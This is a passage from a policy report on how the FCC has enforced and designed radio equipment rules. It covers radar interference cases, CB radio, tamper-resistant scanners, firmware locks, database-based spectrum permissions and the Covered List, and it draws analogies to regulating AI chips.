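These repetitions suggest that the fines were a weak deterrent. For the 12 cases in the table excluding Towerstream, the FCC proposed $267,000 and ended with $215,000, or about $18,000 each. Directlink complained that $25,000 meant nothing to AT&T, and calculated that a fine in proportion to Directlink's own revenue would be $789. The FCC replied that it could fine AT&T more in future if the current approach did not deter. In 2019 the bureau said that $25,000 was the most it could impose for the alleged offence, according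 to Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems*.

The fines may still have deterred other companies, which would not appear in a list of violators. The cases do show that agents could reliably find the radio and end the interference once somebody complained.

### Why a misused radio is easy to detect

A short calculation shows how far away a misused radio can disturb a radar. In free space, with nothing in the way, a radio signal weakens with distance and frequency:

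loss in dB = 20 log₁₀(distance in km) + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 32.44

Suppose a one-watt radio transmits on 5600 MHz, 50 kilometres from a radar on the same frequency. The three terms are 34.0, 75.0 and 32.4, so the loss is about 141 dB. Engineers usually measure signals in dBm, decibels relative to a thousandth of a watt. One watt is 30 dBm, so the radar receives about −111 dBm, which is less than a hundredth of a trillionth of a watt.

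The radar's antenna concentrates on a narrow beam and strengthens signals from that direction by 50 dB, which brings the signal to −61 dBm. The broadband radio spreads its power over about 20 MHz, but the radar receives only a 1 MHz slice, which reduces the signal by 13 dB. Losses between the antenna and the receiver reduce it by another 2 dB, leaving about −76 dBm.

Carroll and colleagues put the radar's own noise at −112.6 dBm, so the unwanted signal is about 36 dB above the noise, or roughly 4,000 times as strong. In their 2009 tests in Oklahoma City, streaks started to appear on the display when the interference was still 6 to 9 dB weaker than the noise. Interference weaker than that might corrupt the radar's data without visible signs.

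This example assumes that the radar beam points straight at the radio. Because the Earth curves and the beam tilts slightly upwards, a radio 50 kilometres away would have to be roughly 400 metres above the surrounding land. A radio on a mountain could be that high, and the FCC traced Rapidwave's signal to a mountain site in Utah, according to TV Technology's *FAA Cites Unlicensed 5 GHz in Radar Interference Case*. The signal from a lower radio would enter through the less sensitive sides of the antenna and lose another 33 dB, but it would still be about 3 dB above the noise if nothing blocked the path.

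Hills and the horizon usually block the signal. When the engineers allowed for terrain, they estimated that a radio on the radar's frequency would need to be about 24 kilometres away if it was 30 metres up, and about 95 kilometres away if it was 300 metres up.

The same arithmetic shows why agents depend on complaints. An agent with a simple antenna 50 kilometres away would receive the signal about 10 dB below the noise and probably miss it. At one kilometre, the signal would be 34 dB stronger and easy to find. The radar detects the signal from a distance, and the agent needs the radar's rough bearing to know where to start.

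Detection therefore depends on a sensitive receiver whose owner cares enough to complain. A radio that breaks the same rules where nobody else uses the frequency may run for years unnoticed. A smuggled AI chip is more like the unnoticed radio, since its calculations do not disturb anyone nearby.

### When violators outnumber agents

The radar cases involved a modest number of companies with fixed antennas. Citizens band (CB) radio in the 1970s had millions of users, many of them in moving vehicles.

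CB is a group of channels near 27 MHz for short-distance personal and business conversations. Users needed an FCC licence, had to identify themselves by call sign and could use only a few watts of power. After the 1973 oil crisis, American truck drivers used CB to find fuel and to warn each other about speed traps, and huge numbers of motorists began using it too. Many never applied for a licence. They used nicknames instead of call signs, and some bought illegal amplifiers to transmit further. Those who did apply overwhelmed the FCC, which received hundreds of thousands of applications a month at the peak.

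Agents could still locate any one of these people by direction-finding, but there were too many to find them all. An agent could need hours to find a driver who talked for half a minute and then drove on, and a fine would have little effect on the next driver.

The FCC changed the citizens band (CB) radio rules instead. It increased the number of channels from 23 to 40 in 1977. In 1978 it banned the manufacture and sale of amplifiers that worked on CB frequencies, which moved part of the burden from millions of users to far fewer suppliers. Congress allowed the agency to drop individual CB licences in 1982, and the FCC did so in 1983 but kept the limits on power and conduct.

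Dropping the CB licence requirement was reasonable because so many people ignored it, but doing so left the FCC without a list of users. In 2000, Congress amended section 302 of the Communications Act to let state and local governments act against people who use unauthorised CB equipment. The CB experience suggests that a rule on every owner of a mass-market device will fail unless most owners comply willingly. This applies less to large AI data centres than to consumer graphics cards, because there are far fewer data centres.

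The FCC has since reduced its field force. In 2015 it voted to close 11 of its 24 field offices, including the one in San Juan, though it said it would keep a presence in Puerto Rico by other means. An earlier plan would have closed 16 offices and removed about half of the field agents, but members of Congress and broadcasters objected. Radar enforcement continued on the island, where the FCC fined several providers in 2019 and 2020. It is hard to tell whether more agents would have found those radios sooner.

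Congress took up illegal use again because of unlicensed broadcasting, known as pirate radio. Operators can move a cheap transmitter to another building after a raid, and many have little money to pay a fine. The PIRATE Act of 2020 raised the maximum penalty to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, before adjustment for inflation. It also required the FCC to sweep the five worst-affected radio markets every year and to return within six months. In 2023 the agency proposed a fine of about $2.3 million against two brothers over a station in Queens, New York, more than ten times what it had proposed for Towerstream, whose radios had interfered with an aviation safety system.

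## How can a radio be kept within its limits after sale?

The FCC can fine an owner after interference has happened, but it has also tried to make illegal changes difficult. Since the 1990s it has moved from sealed circuitry to protected software, and then to radios that must get permission from a database before transmitting.

### Hardware that resists alteration

One early attempt concerned scanners, which are radio receivers that step through many frequencies and stop when they find a signal. Before Congress acted in 1992, more than 22 brands of scanner could pick up mobile phone calls, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999).

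The 1992 law also covered scanners that a user could readily alter to hear such calls. The FCC's rule, section 15.121, gave examples of changes that counted as easy, such as fitting a simple component, swapping a plug-in chip or reprogramming a chip with a personal computer. But in February 1997 a House subcommittee watched a demonstration of how easily someone could modify a shop-bought scanner. Two years later the full committee found that makers were still not building scanners that effectively prevented interception.

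The FCC tightened the rule in March 1999. Its *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) required makers to put the tuning and filtering circuits out of reach, and to design the scanner so that an attempt to convert it would probably break it. The scanner also had to weaken cellular signals by at least 38 dB, a factor of about 6,300, at every frequency it could tune to. Some makers had avoided the old rule by selling receivers that scanned fewer than four frequencies, so the new one covered any receiver that switched between two or more. Makers could also no longer avoid the rule by calling a scanner "test equipment" or selling it as a kit.

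The 1999 rule also applied to owners. It treated anyone who converted even one scanner as having manufactured an illegal one, and the conversion cancelled the scanner's certification, however old the scanner was. A permanent label warned buyers of this.

Applicants for approval had to assess how easily their design could be modified and describe what they had done to prevent it. Approval files normally become public, but the FCC kept circuit diagrams and anti-tampering details for scanners confidential because they would have shown people how to modify the scanners. By analogy, a public approval file for an AI chip would need a similar exception for its tamper protection details.

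The effect of the 1999 rule is hard to judge because phones changed from analogue to digital. Any suitable receiver could play speech from older analogue phones, but the committee reported that equipment for intercepting digital calls cost $10,000 to $30,000, against about $200 for an ordinary scanner. The change in phones probably did more for callers' privacy than sealing scanners did. In December 2025 the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) listed section 15.121 for repeal, on the ground that it protected privacy from obsolete technology. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2026), which put the repeal into effect, set a date of 27 March 2026 unless anyone raised a serious objection. By 10 April the rule's entry in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§§ 15.121-15.122* (2026), was empty. The 1992 statute still stands, since an agency cannot repeal an Act of Congress.

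#### Amateur radios built for conversion

The FCC faced a harder version of the same problem with citizens band (CB) radio. A CB transmitter needs certification before sale, but an amateur radio does not, because amateur operators are licensed and may build and adjust their own equipment. The 10-metre amateur band begins at 28 MHz, just above the CB channels, which end at 27.405 MHz. Importers sold "10-metre" radios with built-in CB capability that a trivial internal change would switch on. The radios also exceeded the CB power limit.

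The FCC responded by changing what counted as a CB transmitter. In 1988 it defined one as a transmitter that "operates or is intended to operate" at a CB station. In a 1996 notice, it said that a radio that users could easily convert was intended for CB. The FCC (1999) applied this reading to one such model in a letter asking the Customs Service to keep it out of the country. FCC rules forbid certifying any radio that covers both CB and amateur frequencies, so classifying these radios as CB transmitters amounted to a ban.

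Enforcement took much longer. In November 2001 the FCC warned Ramko Distributors, an Ohio wholesaler, for selling 41 models of this kind. Ramko disputed the warning, and when the FCC did not answer one of its letters, Ramko said it assumed the FCC had dropped the matter. A 2005 sales flyer offered 16 models, 15 of them from the FCC's list. In March 2007, nearly nineteen years after it first changed the definition, the FCC proposed a fine of $150,000 for 17 models that Ramko had sold or advertised the previous year. The company said it kept records for only two years and could not search its older sales by computer.

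Ramko argued that its radios transmitted only on amateur frequencies as sold, that "every Amateur radio is capable of being modified to work out of band", and that instructions were free on the internet. If the law bans every radio an owner could convert, it might ban amateur radio altogether. The FCC replied that these models had CB capability built in and needed only a simple step to activate it. This distinction is workable, though people could still dispute what counts as "simple". By analogy, a regulator of any restricted product would want to know whether the forbidden capability is missing or merely switched off.

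Law-abiding amateurs did not oppose the FCC on this. In 2004 it proposed a $125,000 fine against the truck-stop chain Pilot Travel Centers for selling the same class of radio. In *FCC issues $125,000 NAL for illegal CB sales*, Sumner (2004) told colleagues in the amateur radio association that he would draft a statement endorsing the fine. The House committee had also taken care in 1999 to protect amateurs' freedom to adjust their own equipment. A ban on easy conversion is much easier to defend when people with good reasons to modify equipment keep the right to do so.

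### Software that accepts only approved changes

Physical barriers matter less when software sets a radio's frequency and power. The FCC first dealt with this in *Authorization and Use of Software Defined Radios* (2001). A software-defined radio is one whose frequency range, signal type or maximum power can change through software alone. The FCC favoured these radios because the same hardware could serve several networks and companies could upgrade it in the field without a recall.

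The order required makers to ensure that a radio would load only software approved for use with its hardware. Each maker would choose its own protection and describe it in the application for approval. The FCC did not prescribe a method because it feared that doing so would hold back industry groups, which were still working on standards for encryption and digital signatures (codes that let a device check who issued a piece of software).

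One commenter wanted companies to submit their radio software for inspection. The FCC decided not to ask for it routinely, because reading the code would take a long time and would not necessarily show whether a device complied. It kept the right to ask, but in 2005 it deleted the specific rule stating that right. From then on, applicants had to describe what the radio software did and how they had protected it, and the FCC would keep the description confidential.

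The 2001 order also addressed a concern that came up again fourteen years later. Intel and an industry group, the SDR Forum, feared that the rules might stop outsiders from changing software that had nothing to do with transmission. The FCC responded by letting any party install or change such software, and gave a web browser as an example. So from the start, the written rule separated the radio's regulated settings from the rest of the device.

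#### The gap that Wi-Fi fell into

Under the 2001 rules, a maker had to prove a product's security only if it chose to register the product as a software-defined radio. The FCC's *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2005) made registration compulsory for some products. It also widened the definition to cover software that controls the circumstances in which a radio may transmit, including dynamic frequency selection (DFS).

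The compulsory rule applied only where the software controlling the radio was "designed or expected to be modified by a party other than the manufacturer". The FCC said explicitly that the rule changed nothing for the vast majority of Wi-Fi equipment. It expected manufacturers to protect their products anyway, and noted that they typically did.

Some companies had argued for an even narrower rule, covering only radios that someone could alter remotely and in large numbers. The FCC refused because a single unprotected radio could be moved into many bands, including those used by the emergency services. That reasoning applies equally to a Wi-Fi radio whose maker never meant anyone to modify it. But the test depended on what the maker expected other people to do, whereas the scanner and CB rules had depended on what a user could easily do.

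In the order, the FCC warned makers that they were responsible for choosing protection that users could not easily defeat. If users could defeat it easily, the FCC would expect the maker to stop selling the product immediately and fix future production. The order did not specify what should happen to units already sold.

#### The 2014 rule for 5 GHz equipment

In the 2014 order summarised in the Federal Register (2014), the FCC said that most of the weather radar interference it had investigated came from radios that had been modified to use frequencies outside their approval or whose DFS had been disabled. It had seen no evidence that stray emissions from properly working equipment caused interference, so it declined to tighten the limits on those emissions.

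Part of the problem was a loophole similar to the amateur one. Two sets of rules covered the top of the 5 GHz range. A maker could get a radio approved under the older set, which did not require radar detection, and a user could then illegally retune it to the radar band below. The FCC merged the two sets.

It also required security in every 5 GHz Wi-Fi device, whatever the maker expected users to do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure Devices* (2026) still requires software that prevents the user from operating the transmitter outside its approved frequencies, power and signal types, and makers must take steps so that an operator cannot turn off DFS. Signed software, a private download network and codes built into the hardware are all acceptable methods. Operators must also use only equipment with DFS switched on.

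The FCC rejected three further measures in 2014:

- Some commenters wanted radios to shut down if anyone tampered with them. The FCC thought the new security would make this unnecessary.
- Radios could have broadcast an identifying code. The FCC accepted from its own field experience that this would help agents find them faster, but was not persuaded that the benefit justified the cost.
- Radios could have checked their location against a database of radar sites. The FCC judged the extra protection too small to justify the expense, though a trade association of wireless internet providers already ran a voluntary database.

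The FCC promised to reconsider the identifying code if interference continued. It did continue in at least some places, since in 2018 and 2019 agents were still finding radios with DFS disabled. Those radios may have been older than the rule, which could not affect equipment already installed on rooftops. The June 2026 regulations still do not require 5 GHz radios to identify themselves.

### The dispute over router firmware

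The 2014 order left the details to later guidance, which caused trouble. Many people replace the software on their home routers with free, volunteer-maintained alternatives such as OpenWrt and DD-WRT. In March 2015 the FCC's engineering office published a list of questions for companies seeking approval of 5 GHz devices. In one of them, the office asked how the device was protected against the installation of third-party firmware, and gave DD-WRT as an example.

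Users and engineers read this as an instruction to lock routers completely. They had reasons to replace the firmware that did not involve breaking radio rules. Router makers often stop issuing security updates within a few years, and replacement firmware can keep an old router safe. Researchers had used it to study and reduce the delays that spoil video calls on busy connections, and community groups had used it to build neighbourhood networks on cheap hardware. A complete lock would end all these uses to prevent a few radio violations.

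In October 2015 Dave Täht, a network engineer, and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, sent the FCC a letter with more than 250 other signatories. They wanted makers to publish the source code that controls the radio, so that outsiders could check compliance, and to fix flaws promptly. This would have helped with mistakes such as the faulty radar detection that engineers found in 2009. It would have done less to stop an operator from disabling DFS, because published code is also easier to change.

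In November 2015 Julius Knapp, the head of the FCC's engineering office, replied that the agency had not meant to ban open-source firmware, and his office rewrote its guidance to ask about changes that would take the radio out of compliance. The FCC was right on the law, because neither the 2014 rule nor the 2001 order forbade software that did not affect the transmitter.

The objectors were still right about what some makers would do. In a typical home router, one package of software runs the web page, the firewall and the radio. The cheapest way to protect the radio settings is to have the router reject any package the maker has not signed, which also stops owners from changing anything else. To protect the radio settings alone, the maker has to put them where the rest of the software cannot reach them, and may need the Wi-Fi chip's supplier to redesign the chip. The maker pays for that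 work, which benefits only a small minority of its customers.

TP-Link, a large router maker, was among the companies that restricted firmware on their American models, and it cited the FCC's rules as the reason. In August 2016 it settled an FCC investigation for $200,000 because its own software had let users choose a country setting under which some routers exceeded their approved power in the 2.4 GHz band. The FCC also used the settlement to address the side effect its rules had on third-party firmware. TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and chip suppliers towards letting owners install such firmware on its 5 GHz routers, with the radio settings still protected.

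A separate $90,000 settlement concerned devices that let users disable DFS. In both cases the FCC penalised the maker for letting users change a setting that the radio rules control.

A rule should explicitly require makers both to lock the regulated settings and to leave the rest open. The 2014 rule specified what makers had to prevent but not what they had to allow, and the easiest way to comply with such a rule is to lock everything. Similarly, if a rule required AI chipmakers to block unauthorised firmware without listing what owners must remain free to change, it might well lead to chips that owners could not repair or audit.

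#### The European Union's version

The European Union included a similar idea in its Radio Equipment Directive, the 2014 law that sets conditions for selling radio products in the EU. Article 3(3)(i) would require certain equipment to accept software only where someone has demonstrated that the equipment and the software comply in combination. Read literally, this goes further than the American rule because it covers software in general, not only software that affects transmission, so a new web browser could need a demonstration of compliance. Free-software groups campaigned against it for that reason. The directive's preamble says that makers should not abuse such checks to shut out independent software, but a preamble does not bind makers as an article would.

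The requirement has no effect until the European Commission adopts a further act naming the kinds of equipment it covers. By 2025 the Commission had studied the matter and consulted on it, but had not adopted such an act. Europe has therefore avoided the American firmware dispute by not applying its rule, so its experience is not evidence of whether a broad rule would work.

### Radios that must keep asking permission

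A lock fixes a radio's limits at the factory. That suits limits that never change, but a radio's safe power and frequency can depend on where it is and who else is nearby at the time. The more recent approach is to grant temporary permission, which the radio must keep renewing through a database.

Listening is not always enough to prevent interference in the 6 GHz band, which the FCC opened to Wi-Fi in 2020. DFS works because a radar transmits from the place where it also receives, so a router that could disturb the radar can detect it. The main existing users of 6 GHz are fixed microwave links, which carry data between towers. The receiving end of a link may not transmit, so a router beside it could disturb it without detecting anything. But the FCC licenses these links and knows where they are, so a database can be used to protect them.

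Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a standard-power access point, the strongest type of Wi-Fi equipment in the band, calculates its own position and estimates the error. It sends both, along with its antenna height, serial number and FCC ID, to an automated frequency coordination system, a database that a company runs with FCC approval. The system checks that the FCC ID is valid, so an unapproved device cannot start. It then calculates how strong the access point's signal would be at each nearby microwave receiver, given the distance, terrain and buildings. Interference must be at least 6 dB below the receiver's own noise, or no more than about a quarter as strong. The system sends back the usable frequencies and a maximum power for each, from 4 watts down to about an eighth of a watt.

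The access point must repeat the request at least once a day. If it fails to make contact on one day, it may keep transmitting until 11.59 p.m. the next day, and must then stop until it makes contact. An access point that last made contact early on Monday and fails on Tuesday can therefore transmit until late on Wednesday, almost three days after its last permission. If the last contact was just before midnight on Monday, the limit is about two days. The grace period spares users an outage whenever their internet connection drops, but it lets access points use out-of-date permissions a little longer.

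The rules for this band match the amount of control to the amount of power, and a weaker device has less to prove:

| Type of 6 GHz device | Maximum radiated power | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-power access point | 4 watts | Must consult a database every day |
| Indoor access point | 1 watt | Mains-type wired power only, built-in antenna, no weatherproof case |
| Geofenced access point | 0.25 watts | Must update a map of permitted areas every day |
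| Very low power device | 0.025 watts | Built-in antenna, no database |

The indoor access point uses a milder form of the hardware approach. An owner can still put it on a roof, but it needs wired power and cannot survive rain, so it is poorly suited to outdoor use. Its design makes that illegal use inconvenient without a database or a lock.

The FCC added the geofenced type in early 2026. The device downloads a map of the areas where each frequency is allowed or forbidden, and compares its position with the map. It has to stop using a frequency within one second when the area it might be in touches a zone where that frequency is forbidden. It registers its FCC ID and model but, unlike a standard-power access point, does not have to report its exact coordinates. This suits portable equipment and gives the database operator less information about where people are, but the regulator has to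 rely on the device to apply the map correctly.

#### Minutes instead of days

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service uses a much shorter interval. It covers 3550 to 3700 MHz, which businesses and network operators share with US Navy radars. A radio in this service must register with a spectrum access system, another type of approved database, and may transmit only on the frequencies and at the power that the system grants. When a coastal sensor detects a ship's radar, the system has 300 seconds to clear the affected radios from that frequency, and each radio must stop or move within 60 seconds of being instructed to.

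A radio that loses contact must also stop transmitting, or an operator could keep it on the air by unplugging the network cable. Under the industry's technical standard, permission to transmit near a protected radar lasts no more than 240 seconds at a time. A radio that cannot renew it must stop within another 60, for a total of 300 seconds. In 2024 the FCC let radios outside the areas where military radars need protection run for up to a day without contact.

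Microwave towers do not move, and new ones take time to license and build, so a day-old permission to transmit is usually still correct. A warship, however, can come over the horizon in minutes. The interval between checks therefore depends on how quickly an old permission could become dangerous, and the FCC was willing to lengthen it where the danger was remote. Proposals for renewable chip licences, covered in a later section, also require choosing an interval.

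#### What a database cannot do

A database can give a reliable answer only if it receives an accurate location. The FCC learned this from its earlier scheme for unused television channels, known as white spaces. In 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters complained that the white-space database held plainly false locations and contact details for many radios, because installers had entered them by hand. The FCC later required fixed white-space radios to determine their positions automatically, and the 6 GHz rules have required this from the start. An applicant for approval must also demonstrate how accurate its method is. White spaces also offer some evidence against relying on listening alone. When the FCC repealed its rules for white-space devices that relied only on listening for other users, it noted that nobody had deployed one.

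A database also cannot control a radio that does not consult it. If an owner can replace the software that makes the daily request, the radio can transmit without asking, and the database operator will see only that the requests have stopped. After three months without a request, the rules treat the device as having ceased operation at that location. Continuing permission therefore adds to the software lock but still depends on it, so the 6 GHz rules require the same protection against modification as the 5 GHz rules, along with secure links that stop a radio from taking instructions from a false database.

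The FCC can now instruct a database operator to stop compliant access points from operating in a particular area, without sending an agent to find each one. It turned down this power in 2014. The power is useful in an emergency, but it also creates a new risk, because a fault at the database operator could shut down thousands of lawful radios. An operator that closes must give at least 30 days' notice and transfer its registrations to another, and the FCC can review what operators charge. Owners of ordinary routers have never needed such protection, because their equipment doesn't depend on another company staying in business.

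## What happens when an approved device changes, or the rules do?

A lock or a database keeps a radio within the limits the FCC approved, but manufacturers may need to change a design after approval, for example when a supplier stops making a part or a researcher finds a security hole in the firmware. Requiring a full application for every change would slow repairs, so the FCC sorts changes by how they affect what the radio transmits. It calls a change that doesn't need an entirely new approval a permissive change.

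| Alteration | What the FCC requires |
|---|---|
| Software that does not affect radio emissions | No filing, and anyone may make the change |
| Class I: the radio performs no worse than in its approved test results | No filing |
| Class II: the radio performs worse than in those results, but within the legal limits | New test results |
| Class III: new software takes a software-defined radio beyond its approved frequencies, signal types or power | New test results |
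| Other changes to maximum power, or to the circuits that set the frequency or put information onto the signal | A new certification |

The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) describes a Class I change as "approved by rule", meaning that a change is approved automatically if it meets the conditions. The company decides for itself whether its change is harmless, and it can be wrong. In the 2009 laboratory tests, one certified radio failed to detect radar, apparently because of newer firmware.

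If an installer modifies a certified radio without the grant holder's authority, the installer becomes the responsible party. Unless they get a new approval, they must attach a label that names them as the modifier and gives their contact details. For products sold on the maker's own declaration of conformity, responsibility passes to the modifier if they are in the United States, or to the importer if the product was modified before import.

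By analogy, a rule for AI chips could make the maker responsible for the configuration it shipped and a buyer who changes the firmware responsible for the result. The radio rule establishes who is responsible once an agent has found the device, but it does little to help agents find one. A provider that has turned off radar detection is unlikely to label the radio with its phone number.

### From named companies to whole categories

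An approved device can also run into trouble without changing, if the government decides that its maker or place of manufacture is a security risk. The Covered List began with the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of March 2020. The FCC publishes the list but does not choose what goes on it. Each entry needs a finding by one of the national security bodies named in the Act, or an instruction from Congress.

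The early entries covered five Chinese companies and their affiliates: the telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. At first the FCC could still approve these companies' products. In the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, Congress told it to stop approving listed equipment, and the FCC's ban followed in November 2022.

Equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua is on the list only to the extent that buyers use it for public safety, government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. The FCC cannot easily check how buyers use a product after the sale, so it refuses to approve any such product from these companies until it has accepted a plan to keep the product out of those uses. Export controls on AI chips also face the problem of checking use after the sale.

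Hikvision and Dahua sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court left them on the list but struck down the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure. The definition included anything "connected to" sectors as broad as food and water, which the court thought could cover most of the economy. The FCC removed the phrase "connected to" in its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* of 22 July 2026.

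On 22 December 2025, a day before Congress's deadline for a security finding on certain drones, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, such as flight controllers, cameras and batteries, to the list. This was the first entry based on where a product was made rather than who made it. On 23 March 2026 the FCC added foreign-made routers intended mainly for homes. Models it had already approved could stay on sale, but new ones could not get approval.

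The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can exempt a product from the router entry with a conditional approval. Netgear, Adtran and Amazon had obtained these for some routers by late April. Applicants must explain their corporate structure and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. A domestic factory is easier for American officials to inspect, but a plan to build one later does not make the routers a company sells in the meantime more secure, so the requirement looks at least partly like industrial policy.

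In *The FCC Covered List*, written for the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, Badgi (2026) describes the same shift from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology, and asks what it means for American businesses and supply chains.

The FCC has not settled what "produced in a foreign country" means. Under the security finding on routers, production includes design and development, so a router assembled in Texas from a foreign design might be foreign. In July 2026 the FCC proposed using a federal purchasing standard, under which a product is domestic if a company makes it in the United States and American parts account for at least 65 per cent of the cost of its components, rising to 75 per cent in 2029. The draft rule combines this test with a second one, about foreign design, using both "either" and "and", so it is unclear whether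 a product must fail one test or both to count as foreign.

### How a security rule nearly stopped security updates

The trouble with updates came from an FCC clarification of 28 October 2025, which barred permissive changes to any approved device that is on the Covered List or would join it because of the change. The FCC reasoned that Congress had forbidden it to approve listed equipment and that a Class I change counts as approved by rule, so even a change that needs no filing would be a forbidden approval.

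The clarification affected relatively few products while the list covered only particular companies' equipment. Within five months it also applied to foreign-made drones and home routers. A router maker that found a security flaw in a model already in people's homes could not lawfully have sent out a fix, even though the FCC had cited security as its reason for acting against those routers.

The FCC dealt with this by waiving its own rule for drones on 21 January 2026, a month after listing them, and for routers on 23 March, the day it listed them. The waivers allowed Class I software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. On 8 May the FCC extended both to 1 January 2029 and added Class II updates.

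Hardware changes needed separate treatment. When a part goes out of production and the maker substitutes an equivalent, it is modifying a listed product. In May the FCC gave AT&T a one-year waiver for limited hardware changes to consumer routers, and in June it gave others to the cable industry's trade association and the manufacturer Sercomm. It cited unavoidable shortages and the risk of disrupting people's broadband.

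In July the FCC proposed to make the software exception permanent for all listed equipment that already has approval. It also asked whether to allow small hardware substitutions under six conditions. One of these, probably through a drafting error, would limit the substitutions to equipment listed because of its producer, which would exclude the foreign-made routers that had needed the waivers.

There is a reasonable argument for blocking updates to some devices. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that listed equipment already in American networks can still receive firmware updates and send data back to its manufacturer. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, argued that blocking updates would make drones less safe. Which argument is stronger depends on why the device was listed. If the government distrusts the manufacturer, the next update may contain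 an attack. If the only objection is that an American company's router was made in a foreign factory, blocking updates leaves a less secure router in the same home. In July the FCC asked whether the permanent exception should cover only products listed because of where they were made, which would follow this distinction.

The FCC's rules had no route for urgent fixes at first, and the agency had to add one later by waiver. By analogy, a rule that approved an AI chip only with one exact version of its firmware would need such a route from the start.

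### Devices that people already own

When the FCC bans new approvals, existing ones remain valid. A company could keep importing and selling a listed model for years. In 2025 the FCC pointed to Huawei routers still for sale on eBay. ZTE had argued that old equipment would leave the market by itself as it became obsolete.

The obvious remedy was to revoke the old approvals, which would also have made the devices illegal to use. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted this for all listed equipment. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies pointed out that equipment approved before the ban took effect in February 2023 has nearly the same capabilities as the banned models. Trade groups for the wireless, cable and electronics industries objected that customers would have to replace working equipment, and asked who would pay.

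Since October 2025, the FCC has been able to limit an approval, so that nobody may import or sell more units but owners may keep using theirs. Two FCC offices must first publish a notice that identifies the equipment, analyses the case for a limit and proposes dates for stopping sales, taking account of stock already in warehouses or in transit. The public has at least 30 days to comment. The offices must give particular weight to the original security finding, but they may decide that economic harm outweighs it. The FCC told them to open proceedings on equipment already on the list as soon as practicable, and to consider whether to limit approvals for every new entry.

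The compromise places little burden on owners and prevents the risk from growing. But it leaves all the listed devices already in service in place, which is awkward if the findings about their danger are correct. The FCC accepted this because it would otherwise have had to take routers and cameras away from people who had bought them lawfully.

#### Does this go beyond interference?

Dahua objected that a sales ban on security grounds had nothing to do with preventing interference, the subject of section 302. The FCC replied that section 302 lets it make rules "consistent with the public interest", that courts have accepted national security as part of the public interest, and that Congress endorsed its approach in the 2021 Act. This is a good answer for equipment on a list that Congress created, but it would be much weaker support for a rule about what an AI chip can compute, where no statute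 directs the FCC to act. The Covered List therefore suggests that Congress can add a new purpose to the approval system, but not that the FCC could do so alone.

### The order of July 2026

The July order extended the ban from finished products to their parts. If the FCC would refuse a type of device from a listed company, it must now also refuse that type from any other company when it contains a listed company's "logic-bearing" hardware. For example, a telephone switch from an unlisted manufacturer cannot get approval if it contains a Huawei processor. The FCC reasoned that a chip runs its own firmware beneath the operating system, where antivirus software does not scan and a later patch may not reach.

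Trade groups complained that "logic-bearing hardware" was vague and far too broad. The final definition borrows the timing-signal threshold for digital devices. That resolves the vagueness but not the breadth, since almost any modern chip qualifies as logic-bearing hardware, including an AI accelerator. Whether the rule restricts a chip depends on who made it, not on its computing power. The FCC declined to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, because it did not think the evidence before it supported doing so.

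The order also dealt with online shops, which account for over 70 per cent of consumer electronics sales. Since 1979 the rules have required an FCC ID to be visible to the buyer at the time of purchase, but this has little effect when the buyer sees only a web page. A marketplace that sells or physically handles a certified device must now display the correct ID. One that merely hosts another seller's listing must check that the ID exists in the FCC's database and make the seller vouch for it. It need not confirm that the ID belongs to the listed product, so a dishonest seller could copy one from a genuine device.

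Small sellers, unchanged older listings and used goods are exempt. This spares people selling an old phone, but it also means that a second-hand Huawei router of the kind the FCC found on eBay can be listed without an ID.

A company on the Covered List must now apply for full certification whenever it changes any of its products, even those not on the list. Other companies can still use the ordinary classes of permissive change. Building drones or routers abroad does not by itself subject a company to this requirement.

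### What the FCC proposed next

The July document also contained many proposals and questions, which had no legal force when the FCC published them. Several are about what happens to an approval over time.

An approval currently lasts indefinitely. The FCC asked whether approvals should expire, perhaps after ten years, and whether expiry should stop only sales or also use. It noted that some consumer equipment lasts less than five years, so a ten-year limit on sales would inconvenience few people. A limit on use would be much harsher, since it could make a working radio illegal to use after a fixed date.

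Revoking an authorisation is slow because a rule more than 70 years old generally requires the FCC to follow the procedure for revoking a radio station's licence, which normally involves a hearing. The FCC asked whether to replace the hearing with written notice and a chance to fix the problem, the minimum that federal administrative law requires. It also proposed automatic proceedings against a company that obtained a conditional approval through serious misstatements to the government.

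Applicants would have to submit bills of materials, which list the hardware and software in a device. For each critical component, they would state who made it, where, and how much of the value each producer contributed. Without such a list, a certification body has little way to notice a forbidden chip deep inside a product.

The FCC also wants someone in the United States to be liable for every certified device. It already requires foreign applicants to name an American agent who can receive legal papers, but some have given false names and addresses. The FCC's proposed penalty of about $730,000 against Eken was for a false statement of this kind. Under the proposed change, an importer could be fully liable alongside the foreign manufacturer, which would give importers a strong reason to check their suppliers.

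The FCC proposal most relevant to AI hardware would create a public register of products that makers approve by their own declaration, with a number for each device. In 1996 the FCC decided that it did not need to know about these products, but it now says it can no longer assume that testing is competent. Data-centre servers are usually approved by declaration, so the register would give the government a list of the AI server models on sale, but would not show where any server is.

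To address modifications by owners, the FCC has also proposed banning marketing that promotes a device's ability to operate outside its approved limits, and it gives research-grade software-defined radios as an example. It asked whether it has the authority to impose the ban and whether the ban would be compatible with free speech. Both questions are reasonable, because a truthful description of a flexible radio can also advertise its misuse.

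### Will the list reach data centres?

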